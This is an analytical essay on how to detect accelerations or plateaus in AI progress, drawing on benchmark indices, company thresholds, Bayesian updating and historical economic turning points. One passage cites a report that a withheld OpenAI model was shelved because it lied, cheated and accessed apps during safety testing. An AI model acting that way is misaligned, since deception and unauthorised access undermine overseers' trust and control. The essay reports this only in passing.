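Productivity statistics measure output per hour across a whole economy, and frontier laboratories employ very few people. If 10,000 AI researchers each became ten times as productive, that would be like adding 90,000 researchers to a US workforce of over 160 million, an increase of about 0.05%. This gain could transform AI research without visibly affecting national figures.

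Better models have a visible effect only when other businesses use them. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 30% on a tenth of the work at firms that employ a fifth of all workers. National productivity would then rise by 0.6%, or 0.3% a year if the change took two years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.4% in the second quarter of 2025. A month later it raised the estimate to 3.3%, a revision three times the size of the yearly AI effect in this example.

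Skill at AI research may also be slow to carry over to other work. Toner and colleagues describe two conditions that would delay it. AI systems might need a lot of new data from each field before they are useful there, and AI laboratories have much better data on their own work than on anyone else's. Many fields also depend on experiments that must be done in sequence, because each result determines what to try next. If both conditions hold, there could be a long gap between automated AI research and large effects elsewhere, which would give governments time to respond. Some participants at the workshop expected little or no gap, because they thought AI that could do AI research would be good at most other things too.

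*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* argues that inertia, regulation and entrenched interests don't have to slow AI development, even if they slow adoption elsewhere. They may keep AI out of hospitals or banks but have little effect inside an AI laboratory. So an ordinary productivity figure is about equally likely in the first year of a plateau, a bottleneck or a takeoff, and should barely change anyone's mind about which is happening.

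### Withheld models and the public record

Public data also depend on what companies choose to release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

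OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so the gap in the public record is short and has little effect on a trend line. But a failed safety test leaves the same gap as a disappointing training run, and outsiders could not have told which it was if OpenAI had not given the reason.

Two decisions that Anthropic made in November affect the data differently. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The delay postpones some real progress, while the release pause only hides progress from the public.

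The pretraining delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. At 15 index points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.7 points, which is less than the typical scatter between models, so the delay might never show up in a chart.

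The delay may not change the course of AI much either. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports modelling in which it sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the postponed run can presumably use the results. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead without much changing when anyone reaches a given capability.

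The release pause could distort the data far more because it has no fixed end. Suppose the public record stays flat while the old trend continues at 15 points a year. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points around the trend, the record falls two standard deviations below it after a little over three months. An analyst who compared the flat public scores with the company's still-growing compute would conclude that each unit of compute was yielding less, which is the sign that is supposed to distinguish a plateau from a bottleneck.

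When releases resume after a six-month pause, the error can reverse, because 7.5 points of withheld progress would arrive at once and could look like the start of a takeoff. But the average rate of progress since the last release before the pause would be unchanged.

Dating each model from when staff could first use it removes both illusions, but companies rarely publish those dates. The next best option is to mark known pauses on the chart and compare the company with others. A real plateau in current methods should affect most developers, while one company's safety policy should affect only its own models. This method is easiest to use when the pause is public. For example, Lotz (2026) reported Anthropic's pause in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* on the day it was announced. If several companies paused together, the comparison would not work,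 and outsiders would need access to internal results.

### Updating on more than one sign

Bayes' rule is a way to combine evidence of different quality. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio:

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if the hypothesis is true / chance of the sign if it is false)

The trend test in the earlier example had an assumed 90% detection rate and the 38% false alarm rate from Ho and colleagues' simulations. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.38, or about 2.4, so an alarm raises the chance of a doubled pace from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to only about 21%.

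Out of 1,000 such situations, progress has doubled in 100, and the test raises an alarm in 90 of those. It also raises an alarm in 342 of the other 900, so only 90 of the 432 alarms are correct.

A second sign then appears, such as a sharp fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Suppose this sign appears in 50% of real accelerations and 10% of other cases. If it is independent of the alarm, it appears in 45 of the 90 real cases and about 34 of the 342 false ones. The probability of an acceleration is now 45/79, or about 57%.

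Independence is the weak point of this calculation. One unusually large training run could cause both signs, since it would raise scores and might also make algorithms look more efficient if analysts underestimated its compute. Suppose that some of the false alarms come from such runs, and that in those cases the second sign is as likely as it would be in a real acceleration:

| Share of false alarms caused by such runs | Probability of acceleration after both signs |
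|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| A quarter | 40% |
| Half | 30% |
| All | 21% |

In the last row, the second sign adds nothing. Even if only a quarter of false alarms share their cause with the second sign, nearly half of the gain from 21% to 57% disappears.

Signs often share a cause. Shortly after Mythos came out, Todd compared two versions of the capability index. Mythos was on trend in one, but in the other it appeared to represent six months of progress in two months. A reader replied that both versions used the same Anthropic scores, which someone had converted to Epoch AI's scale for the first, so the apparent conflict came from a single set of measurements. Revenue and chip rents can also share a cause, because a surge in demand for Claude Code would raise both Anthropic's sales and the price of the chips it runs on. It is safer to group signs by their likely causes and count each group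 about once.

A missing sign is also evidence, but only once it is due. If the trend test has had enough time to catch 90% of doublings and finds none, the probability of a doubling falls from 10% to about 2%. If only a few models have come out since the suspected change and the test would have caught just 45% of doublings by now, the probability falls only to 9%, assuming the same false alarm rate. The lags in the first table should therefore determine how much each missing sign counts. For instance, flat productivity figures six months after a suspected acceleration are only weak evidence against it.

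The 57% is no more precise than the numbers behind it. The 90% detection rate and the likelihood ratio of five are assumptions, and a starting probability of 20% instead of 10% would raise the result to 75%. The calculation is mainly useful for finding which assumption two people disagree about.

### Thresholds for action

How sure someone needs to be depends on what they plan to do. Acting is worthwhile when its benefit in a real acceleration, times the probability of one, exceeds the harm of acting on a false alarm, times the probability that nothing has changed. The benefit therefore has to be almost four times the harm when the probability of acceleration is 21%, but only three quarters of it at 57%. A regulator could reasonably ask companies for internal data after the first alarm, but might want the second sign before restricting how companies use their models.

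Companies have written some thresholds of their own. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording used by the three main frontier developers:

| Company and date | Threshold for automated AI research | Covers expected progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Twice the rate of progress that would occur without significant AI contributions, plausibly because of automation | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | No |
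| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has been used in development, and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | No |

Anthropic's threshold concerns doubling the rate of progress, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth in a year. Because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic can act before any trend test gives a result.

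In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum that outsiders could check. A company would cross it when AI made progress at least five times as fast as the old trend for at least three months. The test compares a company's best model with an earlier one:

rate = (new score − earlier score) / (new date − earlier date)

The models have to be at least three months apart, and the baseline has to come from a fixed period such as 2018–2024. If the baseline kept moving, a steady acceleration would raise it along with the result, and the test might never detect the acceleration.

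Anterola and colleagues argue that five times the pace for three months is equivalent to Anthropic's doubling for a year. Either gives a company an extra year of progress beyond the old trend, since (5 − 1) × 3 and (2 − 1) × 12 both equal 12 months.

This equivalence holds only if the acceleration stops. A company that doubled its pace for three years would gain three extra years of progress without ever reaching the fivefold threshold. The threshold is also very high. With a baseline of 16.4 points a year, a model would have to gain about 20 points in three months to reach it, not much less than the 24 points between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's similar scale. The proposal could work as a minimum that every company should accept, but it would be a poor early warning.

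Anterola and colleagues tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview. It scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline. A rate based on two models is noisy. If each score has a random error of 2 points, the ratio could be from about 1.7 to 3.6, which rules out a fivefold acceleration but doesn't confirm a doubling.

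Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the test is backward-looking. Developers made the gains in a new model before that model could help them, so by the time it crosses the threshold, they have an even better tool for the next round. Anterola and colleagues see this as a reason for every company to accept the minimum, because the true pace is probably higher than the measured one. The lag also seriously limits the test's use to anyone hoping to prepare in time.

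Companies can also affect the result by choosing when to release a model. If a model gained 20 points in three months but the company delayed its release by three more, the measured rate would drop from five times the baseline to two and a half times. Anterola and colleagues recognise this problem and would prefer to use the date a model became available internally. They suggest outside audits may be necessary.

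The test also does not establish that AI caused the faster progress. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether compute grew unusually fast and whether scores on AI research tasks also rose faster. They add that faster progress raises other risks whatever its cause, so a threshold based on the rate of progress can be appropriate even if the cause is unclear. That is reasonable for a rule about safety measures but less helpful for a forecast, because a one-time increase in compute and a feedback loop lead to very different futures.

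### What delay costs

If AI progresses at k times its old pace and nobody notices for d months, it makes as much progress in that time as it would have made in k × d months at the old pace. For example, if the pace doubles and nobody notices for six months, AI makes what used to be a year's progress, and someone who had planned for the old trend would be six months behind.

Faster changes are also easier to detect, which limits how much progress a statistical test misses. The second and third columns below come from the delay formula, assuming a scatter of 2 points and six models a year. The fourth column adds a fixed four months for release and outside evaluation.

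| New pace | Months until the test detects it | Old-rate progress in that time | Old-rate progress with four extra months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 10 | 15 months | 21 months |
| 2× | 6 | 13 months | 21 months |
| 3× | 4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 5× | 2.5 | 12 months | 32 months |

The test misses between 12 and 15 months of old-rate progress at any of these speeds, though the last row is optimistic because 2.5 months would bring only one or two new models. The progress missed because of the fixed lag grows in proportion to the pace. In a fast takeoff, seeing internal models earlier would therefore help more than a better statistical test.

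Two proposals would provide that earlier look. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Evaluators could then test a model as soon as staff could use it, which would remove most of the four months. Brinton would instead let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. That would close the gap between internal and public models, but give companies a strong reason to release a model before it was safe.

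A waiting period would slow the process being measured. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in force throughout a takeoff. Outsiders currently need a year or more to detect a doubling, and even the longer waiting period would give them only a fraction of that time.

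## Turning points that were missed or misread

The delays in the last two sections come from formulas and assumed lags. Past trend changes in AI and elsewhere provide a rough check on those delays.

| Change | When it happened | When someone documented it | Data that could have shown it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows faster | 2010–2012 | 2018–2019 | Chips and training times listed in research papers |
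| Frontier AI improves faster | April–September 2024 | Tentatively in March 2025, on an index in late 2025 | Existing test scores, put on one scale |
| US productivity growth falls | 1973 | Late 1970s | Possibly wages and consumption |
| US productivity growth recovers | About 1995 | 1999–2000 | Wages and consumption |
| US economy enters a recession | December 2007 | December 2008 | Unemployment |
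| Chip clock speeds stop climbing | 2003–2004 | 2004–2005 | Supply voltage and heat |

### Training compute after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010, it doubled in under six months. The faster trend could equally have started in 2012, since using that date barely changes the results.

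Nobody published the faster trend until May 2018, when OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called this "astoundingly fast". But OpenAI's first version included no systems from before 2012, so it couldn't show that growth had sped up. OpenAI added older systems in a 2019 addendum, seven to nine years after the break.

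The raw data had been public all along, and someone only had to collect it from enough papers. The 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous, reports that training took five to six days on two graphics chips. OpenAI used those details, the chips' speed and an assumed utilisation of a third to estimate the training compute, and the result was within 10% of the figure it got by counting operations directly.

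Growth rose from about 0.17 to about 0.63 powers of ten a year, and the dataset has only about three systems a year between 2010 and 2016. If systems scatter around the trend by a factor of ten, the delay formula implies that the change takes about four years to show. Someone collecting the data diligently could therefore have found the change between 2014 and 2016.

In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth in training compute had stalled, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Sevilla and colleagues attributed his conclusion to a small sample and his assumption that there was a single trend. They interpret the data as showing that large companies started a separate line of models in late 2015 that used about 100 times as much compute as the rest, though they aren't confident that the two lines are really distinct.

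AlphaGo Zero was on the upper trend line, the one for large models, and it probably distorted both earlier analyses. OpenAI's trend ended near it, which made growth look too fast, while Lyzhov's comparison began with it, which made growth look too slow. Lyzhov was right that compute was no longer growing more than tenfold a year. But compute for the large models had not stalled, since it was still doubling about every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year.

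### The "wall" reports of 2024

Ho and colleagues dated a near doubling of growth in their index to April 2024, but they published the finding about 19 months later. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 17 record-setting models and estimated growth of 8.3 ECI points a year before the break and 15.5 after it. The 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two rates and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The real change may still have been the jump in September 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

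In the month of the estimated break, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* that progress was slowing. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, GPT-3 had far outscored GPT-2 and GPT-4 had far outscored GPT-3, but GPT-4 Turbo scored only slightly higher than GPT-4. Marcus acknowledged that scores near the maximum can't rise much, so he also looked at a word game on which models still had plenty of room to improve, and found the same pattern. Several companies had also caught up with GPT-4, and none was clearly ahead of it.

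Later measurements support this description of the previous year. Epoch AI gives these scores, with METR's time horizons from the first task suite:

| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 7 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 22 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |

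OpenAI's models gained about 1.5 points in the 13 months before Marcus wrote and 15 points in the next eight months. The early scores are very uncertain (GPT-4's 90% interval is 18 points wide), but the time horizons follow the same pattern. Marcus correctly noticed a slow year but mistakenly expected the slow pace to continue.

Reports of a slowdown became much more prominent in November 2024. The Information, in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, reported that OpenAI was looking for new techniques to make up for slower gains. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and did not consistently beat GPT-4 at programming. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling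 up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*).

In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus took this as proof. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that companies were adding chips as fast as before but "we're not getting the intelligent improvements at all out of it", which is a good definition of a plateau. But o1-preview had already been public for two months, and scored 8 points above the best GPT-4 model of that April.

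Hu and Tong had described the reason in the same article. Laboratories were turning to methods that let a model use more computation on hard questions, and to further training of existing models. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had told a conference in October that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Many readers remembered the wall but not these other methods. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* objected at the time that pretraining is only one part of AI development, and that objection turned out to be right.

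### What the sceptics got right about pretraining

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored 137.2, about 11 points above GPT-4 but 5 below o1, which was already available. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, estimated that its pretraining used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4's. At 4.5 points per doubling, that increase should have added 15 points even without two years of better algorithms. The scores are too uncertain to prove a shortfall, but they are consistent with what Sutskever and The Information had reported.

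xAI had a similar experience. In the August 2025 New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport recounts that xAI pretrained Grok 3 on 100,000 H100 chips and still failed to beat its competitors by much. Its successor, Grok 4, scored almost 9 points higher than Grok 3, and Epoch AI thinks it probably had the same pretraining but far more reinforcement learning.

The sceptics were right that bigger pretraining runs had become a disappointing way to improve models, and some of them knew it months before the public did. Their main error was to treat pretraining as the whole of AI progress. "Wall" was also too strong a word for pretraining itself, because models without reasoning kept improving at about 6 points a year.

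Better data might have corrected this error within months. Nearly all the necessary test scores existed by early 2025, but nobody had combined them into a long-run index. In March 2025, about six months after o1-preview, Kwa and colleagues suggested that time horizons had begun to grow faster in 2024. That delay was short compared with those in the previous section. A simple forecast would have been less helpful. When Ho and colleagues extended the old trend from September 2024, their forecast was only slightly too low over the next year, even though they had deliberately picked the worst starting date.

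### The plateau that was announced after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Two days later Marcus, in *GPT-5*, called it "just the latest incremental advance" and "barely better" than the month-old Grok 4. Newport presented it as a sign that AI "might not get much better than this" and expected steady but gradual advances. An article in The Conversation (2025) suggested that the release might bring an end to ever more complicated models.

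GPT-5 raised the record on the index by just over 1 point, whereas GPT-4 had raised it by about 7. But the record GPT-4 broke was a year old, and the one GPT-5 broke, set by OpenAI's o3-pro, was only two months old. The size of a step depends on the time since the last one as well as on the rate of progress. At 15 points a year, a company that releases a model every two months will improve by 2.5 points each time, and one that waits two years will improve by 30.

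Epoch AI compared progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic gains in both, on the benchmarks people cared about at the time. But users had already seen most of the gains since GPT-4 in o1 and o3 before GPT-5 came out. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attributes the belief that progress had slowed to people's expectations, which seems to be a large part of the explanation.

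GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether scaling still worked. Epoch AI estimates that it used about three times as much training compute as GPT-4 (with a range of roughly one to ten times), while GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. If capability gains per unit of compute had collapsed, there could not have been a 24-point gain with such a small increase in compute.

In the eight months from o1 to GPT-5, the index rose at about 12 points a year. The total rise was about 2 points less than the new trend predicted, a shortfall within ordinary scatter. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford found that the model was on trend in advanced mathematics at release but no better than Grok 4 on abstract puzzles. In its report for June to August, METR (2025) thought that autonomous abilities may have been growing faster than their long-term trend. The plateau claim was therefore doubtful within weeks, and events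 since October 2025 have contradicted it.

Marcus and Newport had a second argument, about persistent failures and usefulness, that a rising benchmark index can't settle. Marcus conceded that GPT-5 might be a moderate quantitative improvement and called it "not a terrible model". The "wall" in that essay was a set of persistent failures, such as invented facts and illegal chess moves. Newport quoted Marcus as saying that he didn't hear many companies describe the models of 2025 as much more useful to them than those of 2024.

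People who had expected very fast progress also had to revise their views. ryan_greenblatt had thought it plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast gains, but concluded after GPT-5 that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough.

### US productivity in 1973 and 1995

Economists have faced this problem for much longer, with better data. Output per hour in US businesses grew about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, about 1.5% a year until 1995, and close to 3% a year over the next decade.

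The first change coincided with an oil crisis and a deep recession, so it was natural to expect growth to recover afterwards. In 1977 and again in 1979, the president's Council of Economic Advisers cut its estimates of what the economy could produce. The cause took longer to find, and in *Accounting for Slower Economic Growth* (1979) the economist Edward Denison still called the slowdown a mystery.

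Simple statistics explain much of the delay. Suppose yearly growth varies by 1.5 percentage points around its average (σ), and the average changes by Δ. After T years, the standard error of the new average is σ/√T, so the change reaches two standard errors when

T = (2σ/Δ)²

T is about five years for the fall from 2.8% to 1.5% and four years for the recovery to 3%. That gives dates of 1978 and 1999, close to when economists actually accepted that each change had happened.

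*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (2007), by Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams, examines how forecasters learned of both changes. The forecasts of the time very closely matched a simple rule that moves the estimate of long-run growth part of the way towards each new figure. This is a sensible way to treat noisy data, but it guarantees a late response to a real change in long-run growth. For example, a forecaster who starts at 2.8% and closes 10% of the gap each year would still expect about 2.3% five years after growth had fallen to 1.5%.

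Other data could have shortened the wait. James Kahn and Robert Rich, in *Tracking the New Economy* (2007), found that productivity figures alone did not give enough evidence of either change. When they added consumption and workers' pay, which should rise with productivity in the long run, their method would have detected the revival within two years. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, reasoned similarly in 1996 that rising profits and fairly stable prices were hard to explain if productivity was as weak as the statistics indicated.

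The statistics later changed in Greenspan's favour. In October 1999 the government began counting business software as investment, which raised measured growth for earlier years too. The original figures that economists looked at in 1997 had therefore understated the revival.

### Recessions and the output gap

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, decides when US recessions begin and end. It waits until it is unlikely to have to change its mind:

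| Recession | Start | Months until announced | End | Months until announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | January 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 12 |
| 1981–82 | July 1981 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 |
| 1990–91 | July 1990 | 9 | March 1991 | 21 |
| 2001 | March 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 20 |
| 2007–09 | December 2007 | 12 | June 2009 | 15 |
| 2020 | February 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 15 |

The committee announced the start of the 1990 recession a month after it had ended. On average, the committee took 7 months to confirm the start of a recession and 15 to confirm the end. These lags are long partly because the committee tries to avoid false alarms.

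The 2007 recession was especially hard to see because early growth figures were too high. The first estimate for January to March 2008 showed the economy growing at an annual rate of 0.6%, and people cited it as evidence that there was no recession. Later revisions showed a decline. Unemployment figures would have been a better guide. By a rule that the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019, a recession has probably begun when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Unemployment reached that threshold in the first half of 2008.

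Forecasters do even worse than the committee because they have to make their calls in advance. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund reported in 2001 that, of 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s, forecasters had predicted only two a year ahead.

The *output gap* is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. Central banks use it to judge whether to raise interest rates, but they have to estimate sustainable output from a trend. If trend growth drops from 4% to 3% and nobody notices for five years, the estimate of sustainable output ends up about 5% too high. The central bank then sees idle capacity that does not exist. The economist Athanasios Orphanides has argued that this happened in the 1970s and led the Federal Reserve to keep policy too loose.

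In *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2002), Orphanides and Simon van Norden compared estimates of the output gap made at the time with later ones. The revisions were about as large as the gaps themselves, mostly because nobody can estimate a trend well at the end of a series, when its position depends on what happens next. Corrections to the published data were a smaller factor.

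Analyses of AI trends have the same weakness. When Epoch AI searched for a break, it left out the first and last tenth of its four-year period, so it could not have placed one in the final five months. This is a sound precaution, but recent breaks are the ones that someone monitoring AI most wants to find.

### Chip clock speeds

For decades, shrinking a transistor made it faster without making the chip hotter. The power a transistor uses is roughly

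P = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance, V its voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension by a factor of 1.4. Capacitance and voltage both fall by 1.4, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast, so each transistor uses half as much power. It also takes up half the area, so heat per unit of area stays the same.

In the early 2000s manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors leaked too much current. With the voltage fixed, shrinking transistors to half their area leaves the power per transistor unchanged and doubles the heat per unit of area. Pat Gelsinger of Intel had warned in 2001 that chips were on course to produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. Intel still expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz eventually.

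The Pentium 4's clock speed doubled from 1.5 to 3.06 gigahertz between November 2000 and November 2002, then took two more years to reach 3.8. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz version in October 2004 and switched to chips with several processors. The programmer Herb Sutter explained the change to a wide audience in *The Free Lunch Is Over* (March 2005), and noted that the trend in clock speed had changed about two years earlier. Tracking voltage and heat would have given more warning than tracking speed.

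This was a plateau in clock speed, since each further shrink in transistor size raised it far less than before. John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote the standard textbook on computer design, estimate that the performance of a single processor grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003 and 23% a year for the next eight years. But the number of transistors per chip kept rising at its old pace, and manufacturers used them to build chips that did many calculations at once, like those AlexNet ran on. A forecaster who had treated clock speed as a measure of all computing would have missed the hardware behind the next big trend in AI.

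### Recurring causes

The most deceptive pattern is a new driver taking over from a fading one. Here is an invented example, in index points per year:

| Year | From the old driver | From the new driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

Progress looks weakest in year 2, just before it speeds up. Experts on the old driver are right about it throughout, and in year 3 they can still truthfully report that it is getting worse. Pretraining and reinforcement learning followed roughly this course in 2023 and 2024. A new driver may not arrive, but the pattern is a reason to look for one, and small, fast-growing uses of compute are a good place to start.

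People are more likely to misread a turning point when they rely on a single conspicuous indicator. They used clock speed in gigahertz to judge computing power, one Go program to judge the growth of compute, and the next whole-numbered GPT model to judge the progress of the field. In each case, a broader measure was available or could have been built from public data.

Data revisions mattered more in economics than in AI, where a model's test results seldom change after publication. But index scores change as new benchmarks are added, and Epoch AI changed its filters to include models from before 2023, whose scores are very uncertain. Leaving those models out did not substantially change its conclusions. Even so, an analyst who wants to know what could be known at the time should keep old versions of the dataset, as economists do.

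Anecdotes drew the most attention after GPT-5. Marcus reported that 3,000 people had petitioned to get an older model back, and that in one prediction market OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. The petition reflected customers' tastes and the market ranked companies, but neither measured the rate of progress. Other informal evidence was excellent. Sutskever and Greenspan each noticed something specific about a process they knew well before it showed up in the statistics. An insider's remark deserves more weight when it names the input that has changed, but it should count as evidence only about that input.

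### False alarms and the choice of cases

The table at the start of this section is a biased sample because it contains only changes that later data confirmed. It can show how late people recognized those changes, but not how often they raised an alarm when nothing had changed. Someone who learned only from these cases would therefore want ever more sensitive tests.

The economist Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that the stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions. A study of only those five recessions would find a warning before each one and miss the four false alarms. Kahn and Rich's two-year detection time has a milder version of this problem, because they designed their method after both productivity breaks were well known.

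Sahm's rule had an excellent record when Sahm proposed it but later gave a false alarm. In July 2024 US unemployment reached 4.3%, enough to cross the rule's threshold, yet no recession followed. Sahm cautioned at the time that the rule might be misleading because part of the rise came from more people looking for work rather than from lost jobs.

Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, saw signs of diminishing returns in April 2024, declared them confirmed that November and repeated the claim of a wall in August 2025. Frontier scores kept rising after each of these. The four claims rest on much the same argument, which was partly right about pretraining, so they aren't four independent failures. Still, given this record, another general claim that AI has hit a wall is weak evidence unless it comes with new data.

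Nobody seems to have kept a full list of claims about turning points in AI progress, including the predictions of sudden acceleration that did not come true. A useful list would record each claim when someone makes it, along with the measure it refers to and the date by which the change should be visible. With a few dozen entries, analysts could estimate a false alarm rate for expert judgement, as Ho and colleagues did for their statistical test.

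## The acceleration of 2025 and 2026 as a worked case

Anthropic's models began to improve faster around October 2025. The most thorough study of that change came out 13 months later. By then Anthropic had published several trend analyses of its own, and its view of AI's role had changed a great deal.

Most of the evidence comes from one index, the AECI. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores link the two sets, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with public ones. Outsiders also can't recompute the index because they don't have the internal results.

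### April 2026: one model above the line

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the capability and safety report that came with the model, gave the slope ratio of AECI scores for two breakpoints, each at the release of an earlier model:

| Breakpoint | Days before Mythos Preview | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
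| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 134 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 61 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both ratios depend on Mythos Preview, which was about 5.8 points above the old line. Those points add 16 a year to the old slope if spread over 134 days, for a ratio of about 2.0, and 35 a year if spread over 61 days, for a ratio of 3.2. Anthropic's range is wider partly because the longer period includes Opus 4.6, which was near the old trend and so makes the new line flatter. The ratios also depend on the position of the old line, since the later breakpoint would give 4.28 only if Mythos Preview were nearly 9 points above it.

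The ratio is just as sensitive to the release date. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February. If the company had released the model that day with the same score, the ratio would have been about 10 with the later breakpoint. If the company had waited until late August, the model would have been on the old trend line and the ratio would have been 1.

In April, then, a careful observer could say that Anthropic had one model four to five months ahead of its trend. The 5.8-point gap was probably not luck, since it is nearly three standard deviations if scores scatter by 2 points. But one model isn't enough to tell a jump from a steeper slope. A CUSUM test for accelerations, with the settings used earlier for slowdowns, would have stood at 2.4, less than half the alarm level of 5.

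Anthropic attributed the gains to human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. It shared some of the details with outside reviewers but not with the public. It also concluded that AI had not compressed two years of progress into one, which was its threshold for automated research, though it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

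The explanation is plausible, because the models available during the work were from a weaker generation, and Opus 4.5 did badly on TasteVal. Still, interviews about who had the key ideas could easily miss help spread across many tasks, such as hours saved on hundreds of small coding jobs.

### Claude Opus 4.7 returns to the old line

Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was about 1 point above the old trend line. If the trend had bent at Opus 4.5, the new line would have put the model about 5 points above the old line, and if it had bent at Opus 4.6, about 10 points above.

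That is evidence against a general rise in Anthropic's pace, but it is weaker than it looks, because Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview are different kinds of model. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which Todd took as a sign that it is about five times larger. If each doubling of compute adds 4.5 index points, the 5.8-point excess would take about 2.4 times the compute that the trend predicts. A bigger training run could therefore explain all of it.

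Outsiders could not check this. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ operations to train, roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend for that date. It could still have been a big step up for Anthropic, whose earlier runs are not public.

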